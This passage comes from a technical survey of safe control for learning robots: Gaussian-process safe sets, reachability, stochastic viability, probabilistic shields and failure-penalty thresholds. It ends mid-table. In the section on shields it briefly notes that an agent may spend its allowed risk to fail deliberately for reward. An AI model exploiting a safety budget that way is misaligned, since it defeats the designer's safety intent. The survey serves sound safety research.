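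*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) addresses that ignorance by defining the two sets over policies instead of places. A policy is in the cautious set if it keeps the system safe and returns it to a known safe set under every model of the dynamics that still fits the data. It is in the optimistic set if it is safe with a small margin under at least one such model. The agent still cannot reach policies that it could discover only by trying possibly unsafe ones.

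## A quadrotor that recomputes its safe set in flight

A quadrotor that is unsure what lies ahead can't stop and wait as a rover can, because it falls if it cuts its thrust. Whether it can recover depends on its height, its speed and the forces acting on it. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) starts from an approximate model of the vehicle and treats everything the model leaves out as a disturbance. The agent learns how large that disturbance may be at each state, and this determines the safe set. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) extended the method and tested it on quadrotors that were learning to fly.

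### From a disturbance interval to a safe set

An on-board controller keeps the quadrotor level, so the state x has only two variables, altitude and vertical speed. The model of Fisac and colleagues gives the vertical acceleration as

k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x),

where u is the thrust command, k and k₀ are constants measured on the ground, and d(x) is the disturbance. The function d is unknown but fixed, so the uncertainty about it is model uncertainty. Subtracting the predicted acceleration from the measured one gives a noisy measurement of d at the current state. A Gaussian process fitted to these measurements gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state, and the interval μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x) contains d(x) with a probability of 95 percent.

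The second step is a game against the disturbance. Let l(x) be the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is nearer, with a negative sign beyond them. The value V(x) is the smallest such distance that will ever occur from x onwards if the controller always acts as well as possible and the disturbance always takes the worst value in its interval. In discrete time, a computer can find V on a grid by starting with V = l and repeating

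V_new(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) }

until the values stop changing. The continuous-time version is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, from which Hamilton-Jacobi reachability takes its name. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. It is the viability kernel of a system with an opponent.

Inside the safe set, the learning algorithm may choose any action. When V reaches zero, a safety controller takes over and applies the action that raises V most in the worst case. The method works with any learning algorithm. It has a cautious set but no optimistic one, so the agent does not seek out informative measurements, and the set changes only with data collected during the task.

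### Braking against an unknown push

The car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared shows how the interval determines the set. Suppose an unknown push towards the wall, perhaps from a slope, weakens the braking by up to d. From speed v, with braking a, the car needs a distance of

v²/(2(a − d))

to stop. If the Gaussian process has a mean of zero everywhere, the worst push in the interval is 1.96σ.

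| σ | Worst push d | Safe distance at 10 m/s | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.3 m | 25 m |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 6.7 m | 26.6 m |
| 1 | 1.96 | 8.3 m | 33.1 m |
| 2 | 3.92 | 12.3 m | 49 m |
| 4 | 7.84 | 313 m | 1,250 m |

A wider interval shrinks the safe set, slowly at first and then rapidly, because the required distance grows without limit as d approaches a. If d reaches 8, no moving car is safe at any distance. An agent with little data may therefore have very few safe states, and Fisac and colleagues note that a very high confidence level can leave the safe set empty.

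V is the distance that would remain between the car and the wall after the car stopped. With σ at 0.25, V is 33.4 metres for a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 60 metres from the wall.

Suppose the true push is 3 everywhere, far outside the interval of ±0.49. The safety controller begins to brake 26.6 metres from the wall, as the model prescribes, but the car needs 40 metres to stop and hits the wall at 11.6 metres per second. Every stored value of V is positive until braking begins. The computation takes the interval as given, so V contains no sign that the interval is wrong. Heim and colleagues likewise note that this approach's safety guarantees are only as good as the model.

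### Checking the model between updates

The car could have noticed the error earlier, because it can measure the push while cruising. Fisac and colleagues use such measurements to update the Gaussian process continuously, but the interval and V stay fixed until the next full computation. At each moment they calculate the probability, given all data so far, that the disturbance at the current state lies inside the old interval. This local confidence starts at 95 percent. If new measurements move the mean push from 0 to 0.4 while σ stays at 0.25, it falls to 64 percent, although 0.4 is still inside the interval. When the confidence falls below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, wherever the vehicle is in the safe set, and the learner gets control back when the confidence recovers. A car that detects the push of 3 at 60 metres and brakes at once stops 20 metres short of the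 wall.

The earlier version by Akametalu and colleagues checks how close the latest measurement is to the edge of the interval. If it is too close, the safe set shrinks to the states with a higher V than the current state, and stays that way until the agent has a new model. For the car at 60 metres, the safe set would lose every state with a V below 33.4 metres.

A theorem in both papers justifies retreating to a higher V. For any level α of at least zero, the safety controller can keep V at or above α if the interval contains the true disturbance at every state where V equals α, even if the model is wrong everywhere else. For example, a car that always keeps V at 5 metres or more never reaches an unexpectedly steep slope in the last 5 metres before the wall. Intervening early leaves more levels to fall back on, and the interval has to be correct at only one of them.

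Ideally, the agent would track the probability that at least one such level exists, which Fisac and colleagues call the global confidence. Computing it requires the joint probability that the interval is right at every state along a level, and the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 points at a time, so they used the local check in their flights. This check guarantees only that, with probability at least equal to the local confidence, the safety controller's action will keep V from falling at that moment. They call it a useful heuristic rather than a proof of safety for the whole flight.

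### The flights

Akametalu and colleagues compared flights with and without their check, using a model whose disturbance bound they had deliberately set too low, at a tenth of the one they had used before. Without the check, the quadrotor left its computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice. With the check, it detected the mismatch immediately and kept contracting its safe set until it reached the grid cell with the highest V, where it waited for a new model. The measured disturbance was outside the interval from the start, so the theorem's conditions did not hold and the retreat was only a best effort.

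Fisac and colleagues reported three further experiments. The learner used a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a feedback controller's gains step by step to reduce the tracking error.

In the first, the quadrotor started in mid-air with all the gains at zero and had to alternate between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The learner first let it fall. At the edge of the safe set the safety controller commanded full thrust, and the vehicle stopped just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learner could make it climb, and after 60 seconds it roughly followed the target. The vehicle never crashed, but the constant interventions slowed learning, because the learner learned little about the effects of its own commands while the safety controller was flying. Akametalu and colleagues had reduced this problem for a simulated pendulum on a cart by adding a penalty that rises steeply near the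 edge of the safe set. Learning to swing the pendulum up then took less time and fewer interventions.

The second experiment tested the updates. The quadrotor began with an assumed disturbance of at most 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction. After 10 seconds of flight it fitted a Gaussian process and computed a new safe set, which took about two seconds. Although the method was working as designed, this set was too large, because the few data points had produced a disturbance interval that was too narrow in places. As the vehicle descended, the measured disturbances approached the edge of the interval, the local confidence dropped, and the safety controller repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the floor. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was larger than the first but smaller than the second, and the confidence check did not intervene again.

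For the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched to a lighter quadrotor and allowed for disturbances of up to 2 metres per second squared. The vehicle followed a slow up-and-down path, and after about 45 seconds they turned on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The effort of staying level in the airflow disturbed the vertical motion too, more strongly near the floor. Without the check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, it detected the mismatch on its way down and avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight, without recomputing the safe set.

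The fan experiment is good evidence that the check can catch an error that would otherwise cause a crash, but it included only one flight per condition, and the conditions suited the check. The airflow grew stronger as the quadrotor descended, so the mismatch appeared while there was still room to climb. A disturbance that began abruptly just above the floor could have left no time to react. The fan also violates the assumption that the disturbance depends only on the state, because the air at the same height was calm before the fan was turned on. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less.

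### One probability for the whole set

The 95 percent in these flights applies to the disturbance at one state, not to the safe set. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) obtains a probability for the set itself. Its method needs no approximate model because its Gaussian process describes the complete dynamics, including the effect of the control. The earlier method assumes for simplicity that the disturbance is independent of the control, which is a better assumption for a slope than for worn brakes, since worn brakes change the effect of the control.

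To choose the width of the intervals, they draw 1,000 random functions from the fitted Gaussian process. For each function, they find the largest deviation from the mean, in standard deviations, anywhere on the grid of states and controls. For 90 percent confidence, they use the 901st smallest deviation as the width. In a test with two state variables and 100 observations, the width was 4.73 standard deviations. Covering the velocity at a single point with the same probability would take only 2.15. The resulting safe set contained 74.6 percent of the true one. An earlier method based on a limit on slope recovered 51.3 percent, even with a limit computed from the true dynamics.

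The joint guarantee therefore requires a moderate increase in width here, to roughly double. But the probability is correct only if the true dynamics are a typical draw from the Gaussian process, as this test ensured by construction. In a second test, on polynomial dynamics, the safe set covered 92.4 percent of the true one with a smooth covariance function and 57 percent with a rougher one. All the sets lay inside the true one. However, Oh and colleagues calibrated the width on only 10,000 of the 100 million grid points in that test, while their theorem for this choice of width requires all of them. Both tests used noise-free measurements.

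### More than a few state variables

Recomputing the set took only two seconds because the model had two state variables. On a grid with 100 values per variable, adding two more variables would increase the time to more than five hours.

Updating the old value function saves time compared with starting from scratch. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) do this in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, updating V one to three times per second while the robot moves. A faster variant recalculates only states near the edge of the safe set, and rechecks the whole edge if the disturbance bound grows. It adapted to unmodelled wind on a real quadcopter. The full guarantee holds only once the updates have converged, and the grid still limits the method to about five state variables.

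Neural networks can represent V without a grid, but training them takes too long to repeat in flight. In *From Space to Time*, Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) therefore do the training in advance, for disturbance bounds that grow over time at different rates. In flight, the drone measures the disturbance and how fast it is changing, then projects continued growth at that rate. If the disturbance is 0.5, its maximum is 2 and it grows by 0.3 per second, the drone has five seconds to get back to a fallback region that is safe even at the maximum. The designer has to know the maximum disturbance, how quickly the disturbance can vary in space, and the fallback region.

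They simulated 50 flights between buildings, with wind that strengthened towards the ground.

| Value function | Flights with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Neural network, disturbance assumed constant | 90% |
| Neural network, disturbance assumed to grow | 34% |
| Grid, disturbance assumed constant | 96% |
| Grid, disturbance assumed to grow | 2% |
| Grid, maximum disturbance assumed everywhere | 0% |

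The last controller was safe but often stayed in its starting region. The gap between 34 and 2 percent comes largely from errors in the network, and many of the violations occurred away from strong wind. In tests on a real drone with six state variables, the drone crashed in four of five flights with the network that assumed a constant disturbance, and in none with the new network. Five flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. The disturbances were also artificial, added to the position data in software.

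Neural networks can now handle far more than six variables. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) report accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions, for systems in which controls and disturbances enter the dynamics linearly. But *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* notes that neural approximations generally come without guarantees. *ConDR* (2026) trains the network so that its errors tend to make the unsafe set too large rather than too small, and tolerates a mismatch between model and system up to a chosen size. The method reduced collisions when used as a safety filter in simulation, but the designer still has to choose a size that covers the real mismatch. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making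 in World Models* (2026) instead calibrates the set of possible disturbances from data, and solves the worst-case game inside a learned neural model of the system.

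## Safe sets under random disturbance, and shields built from them

The quadrotor's safe set accounts for the worst disturbance in an interval at every state. This suits a force that is unknown but fixed, such as the push of a slope. Gusts vary from moment to moment, and a long run of the worst ones is unlikely. A designer who knows how often each gust occurs can define the safe set by the probability that the vehicle stays within its limits. That probability depends heavily on how long the vehicle has to stay safe.

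### The stochastic viability kernel

Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, define the stochastic viability kernel at confidence level β as the set of states from which some policy keeps the system within its limits until a final time T with probability at least β. This probability applies to the whole run. They assume that the designer knows the dynamics and the distribution of the noise, so the only uncertainty is from process noise.

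Let V(t, x) be the highest probability, over all policies, of staying within the limits from time t to time T when starting in state x. At time T it is 1 for an allowed state and 0 for any other. At earlier times it is 0 outside the limits, and inside them

V(t, x) = max over u of E[ V(t + 1, f(x, u, w)) ],

where u is the action, w the noise, f(x, u, w) the next state and E the average over the noise. The formula holds because the noise at each step is independent of the past. The best policy from the next state onwards then doesn't depend on how the system got there, so a computer can start at T and work backwards one step at a time.

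The kernel at level β contains the states with V(t, x) ≥ β, so a single backward pass gives the kernels for all confidence levels. If the noise has finitely many possible values, the recursion at β = 1 becomes the deletion algorithm for the viability kernel with a stricter test, which keeps a state only if some action leads to a kept state for every noise value.

### A walker that cannot stand still

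Doyen and De Lara illustrate the kernel with a walker on a line who must stay at position −1, 0 or 1. At every step the walker must move one place left or right. Noise then pushes the walker one more place left or right, each with probability 1 percent.

From either edge, the best move is to the centre, and no single push from there leads out. From the centre, the walker has to step to an edge, where an outward push ends the run and an inward push leads back to the centre. Each backward step of the recursion therefore computes

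new V(0) = 0.98·V(±1) + 0.01·V(0)

new V(±1) = 0.98·V(0) + 0.02·V(±1),

starting from 1 at all three positions.

| Steps left | Survival from the centre | Survival from either edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| 40 | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| 100 | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 0.68% |

The paper gives a survival probability of about 67 percent for 40 steps from the centre, instead of about 82 percent, because of an error in its transition matrix. The matrix keeps the walker at the centre with probability 98 percent, even though the only controls are −1 and +1. It still includes the 1 percent risk of stepping to an edge, so the walker runs that risk on every step instead of every second one, and 0.99 to the power of 40 is about 67 percent. Three of the nine paths that Doyen and De Lara simulated left the allowed positions, but this doesn't reveal the error, because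 three or more failures in nine runs would occur about 22 percent of the time even with a survival probability of 82 percent.

The kernel changes with both the confidence level β and the time left. With one step left and β = 0.995, it contains the two edges but not the centre, which is furthest from the limits. With 40 steps left, it contains all three positions at β = 0.8 but none at β = 0.9. At β = 0.9, it contains all three if at most 20 steps remain, only the edges if 21 remain, and none if more remain.

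### How fast the risk accumulates

The walker takes a 1 percent risk on every second step, so in the long run each step multiplies the walker's survival probability by 0.995. That probability tends to zero, so over an infinite horizon the kernel is empty at every positive confidence level. It would also be empty for a walker who lasts two million steps on average instead of 200, so it can't be used to distinguish the two.

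Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *EigenSafe*, use the decay rate itself as the measure of safety. For a fixed policy, they write the survival probability after t steps from state x as approximately

c·φ(x)·γᵗ,

where c is a constant. The number γ is the largest eigenvalue of the recursion, which means the factor by which survival shrinks per step once the starting position no longer matters. The function φ ranks the states by their relative safety. Under the walker's best policy, γ is 0.99501, the decay rate in the table, and φ is 1 at the edges and 0.995 at the centre. The approximation requires, among other things, that the system can get from any safe state to any other before it fails. If it could get stuck in one of two separate regions, each region could have its own rate.

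Jang and colleagues learn γ and a version of φ for state-action pairs from recorded transitions, without a model of the dynamics. In one test, a robot arm had to pour almonds from a bowl into a pan without spilling them or hitting anything. A policy trained on human demonstrations proposed 50 actions at a time, and the arm executed the one with the tenth-highest safety score. In 20 trials each, this gave a higher number of safe and successful runs than the same policy without the scores. Always taking the top-scoring action worked less well, which they attribute to unreliable scores for actions unlike any in the data. They also warn that the method may overestimate safety while the policy is still changing, so a learned γ close to 1 does not guarantee safety.

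Stochastic barrier functions do give a guarantee, but a looser one. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, look for a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state and at most η at the start, and rises by at most β per step on average. (This β is a rate of increase, not a confidence level.) The system then stays safe for N steps with probability at least

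1 − (η + β·N).

For the walker, B can be 0 at the edges and 0.0051 at the centre, which makes β about 0.005. The lower bound on the probability of surviving 40 steps is then 79.6 percent, close to the true value of 81.7 percent. The bound falls by the same amount at every step, while the true probability shrinks by a constant factor. After 200 steps the bound reaches zero, although the walker still survives with probability 37 percent. For an infinite horizon, β has to be zero.

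### Sets in which the system can remain

A system that starts in the stochastic viability kernel may leave it immediately without breaking any limit. With one step left and β at 0.995, the kernel consists of the two edges, but a walker who starts at an edge will most likely move to the centre. If the task then continues for another step, a walker at the centre no longer meets the required level.

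Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, require the system to remain in the set itself. A set is a probabilistic controlled invariant set for N steps at level ε if, from each of its states, some policy keeps the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least ε. To find the largest one, they compute the kernel, treat it as the new set of allowed states, and repeat until nothing changes. For one step at level 0.995, the first round deletes the centre. A walker at either edge then has at best a 2 percent chance of staying in the set of two edges, so the second round deletes them too, leaving the set empty. For 40 steps at level 0.8, the first round deletes nothing, so all three positions form such a set.

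Under the stricter definition, a system that is still in the set after N steps has a probability of at least ε of staying there for the next N steps. The probability of staying for k such periods is therefore at least ε^k. In one example, Gao and colleagues show that a controller can keep a room between 23 and 28 °C for 50 minutes with probability at least 0.98. For a whole day, this gives a probability of at least 0.56.

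That bound is very pessimistic, because 0.98 applies to the worst starting temperature. In the example, a controller that holds the average temperature at 25.5 °C keeps it five standard deviations of the noise from both limits, and the room leaves the range about once in three years. The probability that the room stays in range forever is still zero, and whether that matters depends on how fast the probability of staying in range decays over time.

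### Staying safe forever

A system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever only if there is a set it can remain in with certainty, whatever the noise. Control theorists call this a robust controlled invariant set. Gao and colleagues prove that every non-empty infinite-horizon probabilistic invariant set with a probability level above zero contains one.

In the walker example, the probability of leaving the allowed positions within two steps is at least 0.98 percent from any position and under any policy. The chance of surviving n such pairs of steps is therefore at most 0.9902 to the power of n, which tends to zero. If the walker could also stand still, the probability of surviving forever would rise from zero to one. All three positions would then form a refuge, because a walker standing still at the centre can't leave in one push, and a walker at an edge can step back to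 the centre.

Values in between arise when the system must take risks to reach a refuge. If the refuge is five steps away and each step carries a 1 percent risk, the walker has about a 95 percent chance of staying safe forever. In another example by Gao and colleagues, a robot on a 4 by 4 grid with obstacles drifts sideways on a fifth of its forward moves, but one cell holds it permanently once it arrives. They compute the positions and orientations from which the robot can avoid the obstacles forever with probability at least 0.9.

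The room has no refuge because its noise follows a normal distribution, which gives disturbances of any size a nonzero probability. If such noise acts on every step, it eventually drives the state out of any bounded range. An infinite-horizon guarantee for such a system therefore requires a limit on the size of the disturbances, and it applies only if the actual disturbances stay within that limit.

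Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, assume such a limit but do not require the designer to know how likely each disturbance is. They consider systems with a fixed controller and prove that, under mild conditions, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a refuge. Their method first computes a refuge from the dynamics and the range of the disturbances, without using probabilities. It then uses recorded disturbances to show that the system probably reaches the refuge in time.

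The second part requires finding a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe region and grows by a factor γ > 1 at every step until the system reaches the refuge. Suppose h starts at 0.1 or more, never exceeds 0.8 outside the refuge, and grows by 25 percent per step. The system must then reach the refuge within ten steps, because h would otherwise pass 0.8. If the growth condition holds at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, the system reaches the refuge safely, and stays safe forever, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ, where K is the number of steps. With ε at 0.001 and K at 10, this bound is 99 percent.

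The number of recorded disturbances they need is

M ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + m),

where m is the number of adjustable parameters in h and δ is the chance that the sample is misleading. With 20 parameters and δ at 0.01, M is about 49,000. The result contains two separate probabilities. The 99 percent for the run describes process noise. The 99 percent confidence in the sample describes model uncertainty, here about the distribution of the disturbances, and more data can raise it.

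### Estimating the set when the dynamics are unknown

A reinforcement learning agent usually also has to learn the dynamics. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates a finite-horizon invariant set from recorded transitions. The method assumes that the designer can describe each state-action pair by a list of known features φ(x, u), and that the probability of every outcome is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. The physical system does not have to be linear.

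Under this assumption, the average in the backward recursion is also a weighted sum of the features, whatever function the agent averages. Each backward step then becomes a linear regression. The agent fits the weights to its data and subtracts a margin proportional to

σ(x, u) = √(φᵀ·V⁻¹·φ),

where the matrix V summarises the features in the data. If every state-action pair has a feature of its own, σ is simply 1/√(n + 1) after n trials of that pair, so 99 trials give 0.1. Shared features let the agent learn about a pair from trials of similar ones. The states whose survival probability is still high enough after the subtraction form a cautious set.

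The theorem covers one evaluation of the recursion for a set chosen in advance, with independent data for each backward step. But the agent has to search for a set that the recursion leaves unchanged, and it reuses its data as it explores. Hashimoto and colleagues state that their guarantee does not extend to this procedure without a further argument. The method also needs an initial safe set.

### Shields that judge one action at a time

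Once an agent has safety probabilities for its actions, it can use them as a *shield*, a component that removes risky actions from the agent's choices while it learns. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute the probability of failure after each action, on the assumption that the agent chooses as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows an action if

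δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action.

The shield allows only the safest actions at δ = 1, actions with up to twice the smallest available risk at δ = 0.5, and all actions at δ = 0. Because the threshold is relative, the shield always allows at least one action, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

They tested the shield in Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They first learned how ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. To compute the risks, they left out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger. For a classic maze, this reduced the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹², and looking only ten steps ahead reduced the computation further. The table shows the results over 300 training games.

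| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield helps the agent learn, and in the largest maze it raised the score even though the agent never won. A game ends only when Pac-Man collects every dot or gets caught, so the agent was caught in every game it didn't win. Even with the shield, this happened in 16 percent of games against one ghost and in every game against four. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts.

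A longer horizon would not solve the problem entirely, because the rule rates each action as if the agent would be careful afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot can park at any step, with a 0.5 percent risk of a collision, or drive on, with a 1 percent risk and the same choice at the next step. The shield rates driving on at about 1.5 percent, which is 1 percent now plus nearly 0.5 percent for parking next. With δ at 0.3, it allows risks of up to 1.67 percent, so driving on is allowed every time. A robot that drives on 100 times has a 63 percent chance of a collision.

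Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can lead to failure with high probability. They consider rating each action by the worst choices that could follow it, which would give a real guarantee. But a shield built on these ratings could leave the agent with no permitted action, or restrict it too much to be useful.

### Shields that track the remaining risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the risk of the whole run by making the agent keep account of it. They add a number q to the state, the highest probability of failure that the agent may still incur. At the start, q equals the limit p for the run. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a level to each state the action could lead to, subject to two conditions:

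- The average of the assigned levels, weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most q.
- No state gets a level below the smallest failure probability achievable from it. A failed state therefore always gets level 1.

Suppose the delivery robot has a risk limit of 5 percent, and driving on carries a 1 percent chance of collision. The robot gets through with probability 0.99, and its new limit is then (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99, or 4.04 percent. Three more moves reduce the limit to 3.07, 2.09 and 1.10 percent. A fifth would leave 0.10 percent, less than the 0.5 percent that parking requires, so the shield doesn't allow the robot to drive on with probability 1. The robot may still choose at random, driving on with a probability of up to 61 percent. At that maximum, the total risk equals the original limit of 5 percent.

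The risk level can also rise. If an action leads with equal probability to a flat floor or a steep ramp, a robot with 4 percent risk left can assign 8 percent to the ramp and 0 percent to the floor, provided it can avoid all risk on the floor. This is like dividing a risk limit unequally between time steps, except that the robot can also divide it between places it may never reach.

The proof that the total risk stays below p uses induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in a state that has already failed, whose level is also 1, and 0 in every other state. If the risk of failing within n steps never exceeds a state's level, then the risk within n + 1 steps is at most the average level of the next states, which is at most q. The bound therefore holds for runs of any length. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also show that the best policy under the shield comes close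 to the best of all policies that respect the limit. The gap depends on how accurately the designer computes the smallest failure probabilities. Ordinary value iteration approaches these probabilities from below, which would make states look safer than they are, so they use variants that also give upper bounds.

Over an unlimited run, no shield of this kind exists for the walker at any risk limit below 100 percent, because the smallest achievable failure probability is 100 percent. The designer would have to cap the length of the run and include the number of remaining steps in the state. The risk limit also applies to each run separately, so an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes with a limit of 1 percent can be expected to fail up to ten times. The agent may even use its remaining allowed risk to fail deliberately if this increases its reward. Joint chance constraints on a whole policy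 have the same weakness.

The guarantee also requires a finite number of states and exact knowledge of the transition probabilities that matter for safety. If the true risk of a collision is 2 percent per move but the model uses 1 percent, the robot that drives on four times and then parks runs a total risk of about 8 percent, while its calculated risk is less than 5 percent. Later work relaxes the requirement for a known model. *ProSh* (2025) applies probabilistic shielding to model-free reinforcement learning, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the shield as the agent learns the transition probabilities.

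## Policies trained with failure penalties: how much of the safe set must be known

A shield needs a failure probability for every action the agent might take. An agent that already has a policy will never consider most of those actions, so a safety constraint can be wrong about them without causing a failure. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani and colleagues identify which errors matter. Two other papers from the same group penalise failure in the reward instead of using an explicit constraint, and examine when the best policy then stays in the viability kernel.

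### The critical set

Suppose a policy, called the nominal policy, does its task well but is not always safe. A constraint lists the state-action pairs the agent may use, and in each state the agent takes the permitted action closest to the nominal policy's action. If the constraint is the viable set, this gives the safe policy that departs least from the nominal policy, but other constraints can give the same policy.

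The *critical set* contains, for each viable state, the unviable actions that are at least as close to the nominal action as the nearest viable action is. Massiani and colleagues prove that a constraint that includes the nearest viable actions gives the right policy throughout the viability kernel if and only if it excludes the entire critical set.

When the car is 30 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, any braking of at least 3.8 metres per second squared is viable. If the nominal policy brakes at 3, the nearest viable braking is 0.8 away, so the critical set in this state runs from 2.2 up to 3.8. A constraint that wrongly permits zero braking and wrongly forbids braking at 7 still makes the car brake at 3.8. If the nominal policy brakes at 5, the critical set in this state is empty and the constraint need not exclude any action.

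This reduces the exploration an agent needs. The agent can follow the nominal policy as closely as its current estimate of the constraint permits. If the estimate wrongly permits critical actions, the agent takes the one closest to the nominal policy and learns from the outcome. It never has to try unviable actions further from that policy. The convergence theorem of Heim and colleagues, by contrast, requires endless random trials of every state-action pair. Each correction still takes the agent out of the kernel and so leads to a failure.

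Massiani and colleagues tested this on the simulated spaceship. They used the Gaussian-process algorithm of Heim and colleagues, but the agent stayed close to a simple linear policy instead of choosing the most uncertain actions. Starting from a conservative estimate, it collected 196 samples in 20 episodes and crashed four times. Its final estimate left out 43 percent of the viable set, but its actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2 percent of the thrust range on average, and by 10 percent at most. With a nominal policy that picks actions at random, every action that leaves the kernel is critical, and the estimate left out only 9 percent of the viable set after 197 samples.

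The theorem does not explain how a constraint that wrongly excludes a nearest viable action comes to include it. In the experiment, the Gaussian process added such actions by generalising from neighbouring trials. The critical set also changes with the policy, which a reinforcement learning agent keeps updating. An unviable action that the constraint had permitted without consequences may then become the closest permitted action.

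### How large the penalty must be

Engineers often train an agent for both task performance and safety by subtracting a penalty from its reward when it fails. They usually choose the size of the penalty by rule of thumb. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any penalty above a finite threshold ensures that every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state and earns as much as any safe policy can. They call the resulting value function, which gives the highest achievable total of rewards minus penalties from each state, a *safe value function*.

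Suppose one route pays 1 on each of three steps and then ends in failure, while a safe route pays nothing. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ. With a penalty p, the unsafe route is worth 1 + γ + γ² − γ³p, so the agent prefers the safe route if

p > (1 + γ + γ²)/γ³.

The threshold is about 3.7 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 14 at 0.5. Three steps of delay leave 73 percent of the penalty in the first case but only an eighth in the second. If the unsafe route pays for longer before it fails, the threshold rises steeply for a short-sighted agent:

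| Paid steps before failure | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 18.7 | 2,046 |
| 30 | 35 | 226 | 2.1 billion |

Once the penalty is above the threshold, raising it further does not change which policies are optimal. The penalty lowers the value only of policies that fail, and these are already worse than the best safe policy.

The proof requires deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards and a limit on how long an agent can put off failure after leaving the kernel. Without that limit, the agent could delay the penalty until discounting had made it negligible. Every deterministic system with finitely many states and actions has such a limit, but many smooth models of physical systems do not. Massiani and colleagues argue that these models are unrealistic near the edge of the kernel. In one standard walking model, for example, a robot that is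 bound to fall can take infinitely many steps first.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar threshold. Their agent receives −C on every step after a failure, and C must exceed

(r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step and H is the longest possible delay. With rewards between 0 and 1, a delay of three steps and a discount factor of 0.5, C must exceed 7. Summed over all later steps, this is the same 14 as before.

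To choose a penalty, an engineer therefore needs to know the failure set, the range of rewards and the longest delay, but not the viability kernel. Training can reveal the kernel if the only reward is a penalty for failing, because a state's value is then zero inside the kernel and negative outside. But the difference can be tiny. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash into a planet nor drift out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. With a penalty of 1, the value of leaving the kernel could be as high as −0.0054, so a small error in the learned values would hide the boundary.

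The threshold also depends on the task reward. When the satellite received a reward of 1 only for resting at its target distance, any positive penalty was enough. Rewarding it for being near that distance at any speed raised the necessary penalty to 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved also received the reward as it passed. When the task instead subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, the penalty had to be at least 136, because staying safe could now lose a lot of reward.

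With such costs, an agent that looks further ahead may need a larger penalty. If the safe route in the first example costs 1 per step forever, the threshold is 30 at a discount factor of 0.5, about 17 at 0.9 and 106 at 0.99.

An engineer who cannot calculate the threshold might choose a very large penalty instead. The theorem allows this, but such penalties can cause numerical problems and poor exploration when a neural network approximates the values. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee still holds under such approximation.

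### Penalties when outcomes are random

With random dynamics, the result depends on whether any policy can avoid failure whatever the noise. If one can, Massiani and colleagues expect their theorem to hold with the viability kernel replaced by a smaller set that accounts for the noise, but they do not prove this. If no policy can, or if the designer accepts some risk in return for reward, the penalty determines how the policy trades risk against reward, and raising it can make the policy worse.

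Suppose a delivery robot has three options, and its designer accepts a failure risk of at most 1 percent:

| Option | Average reward | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0% |
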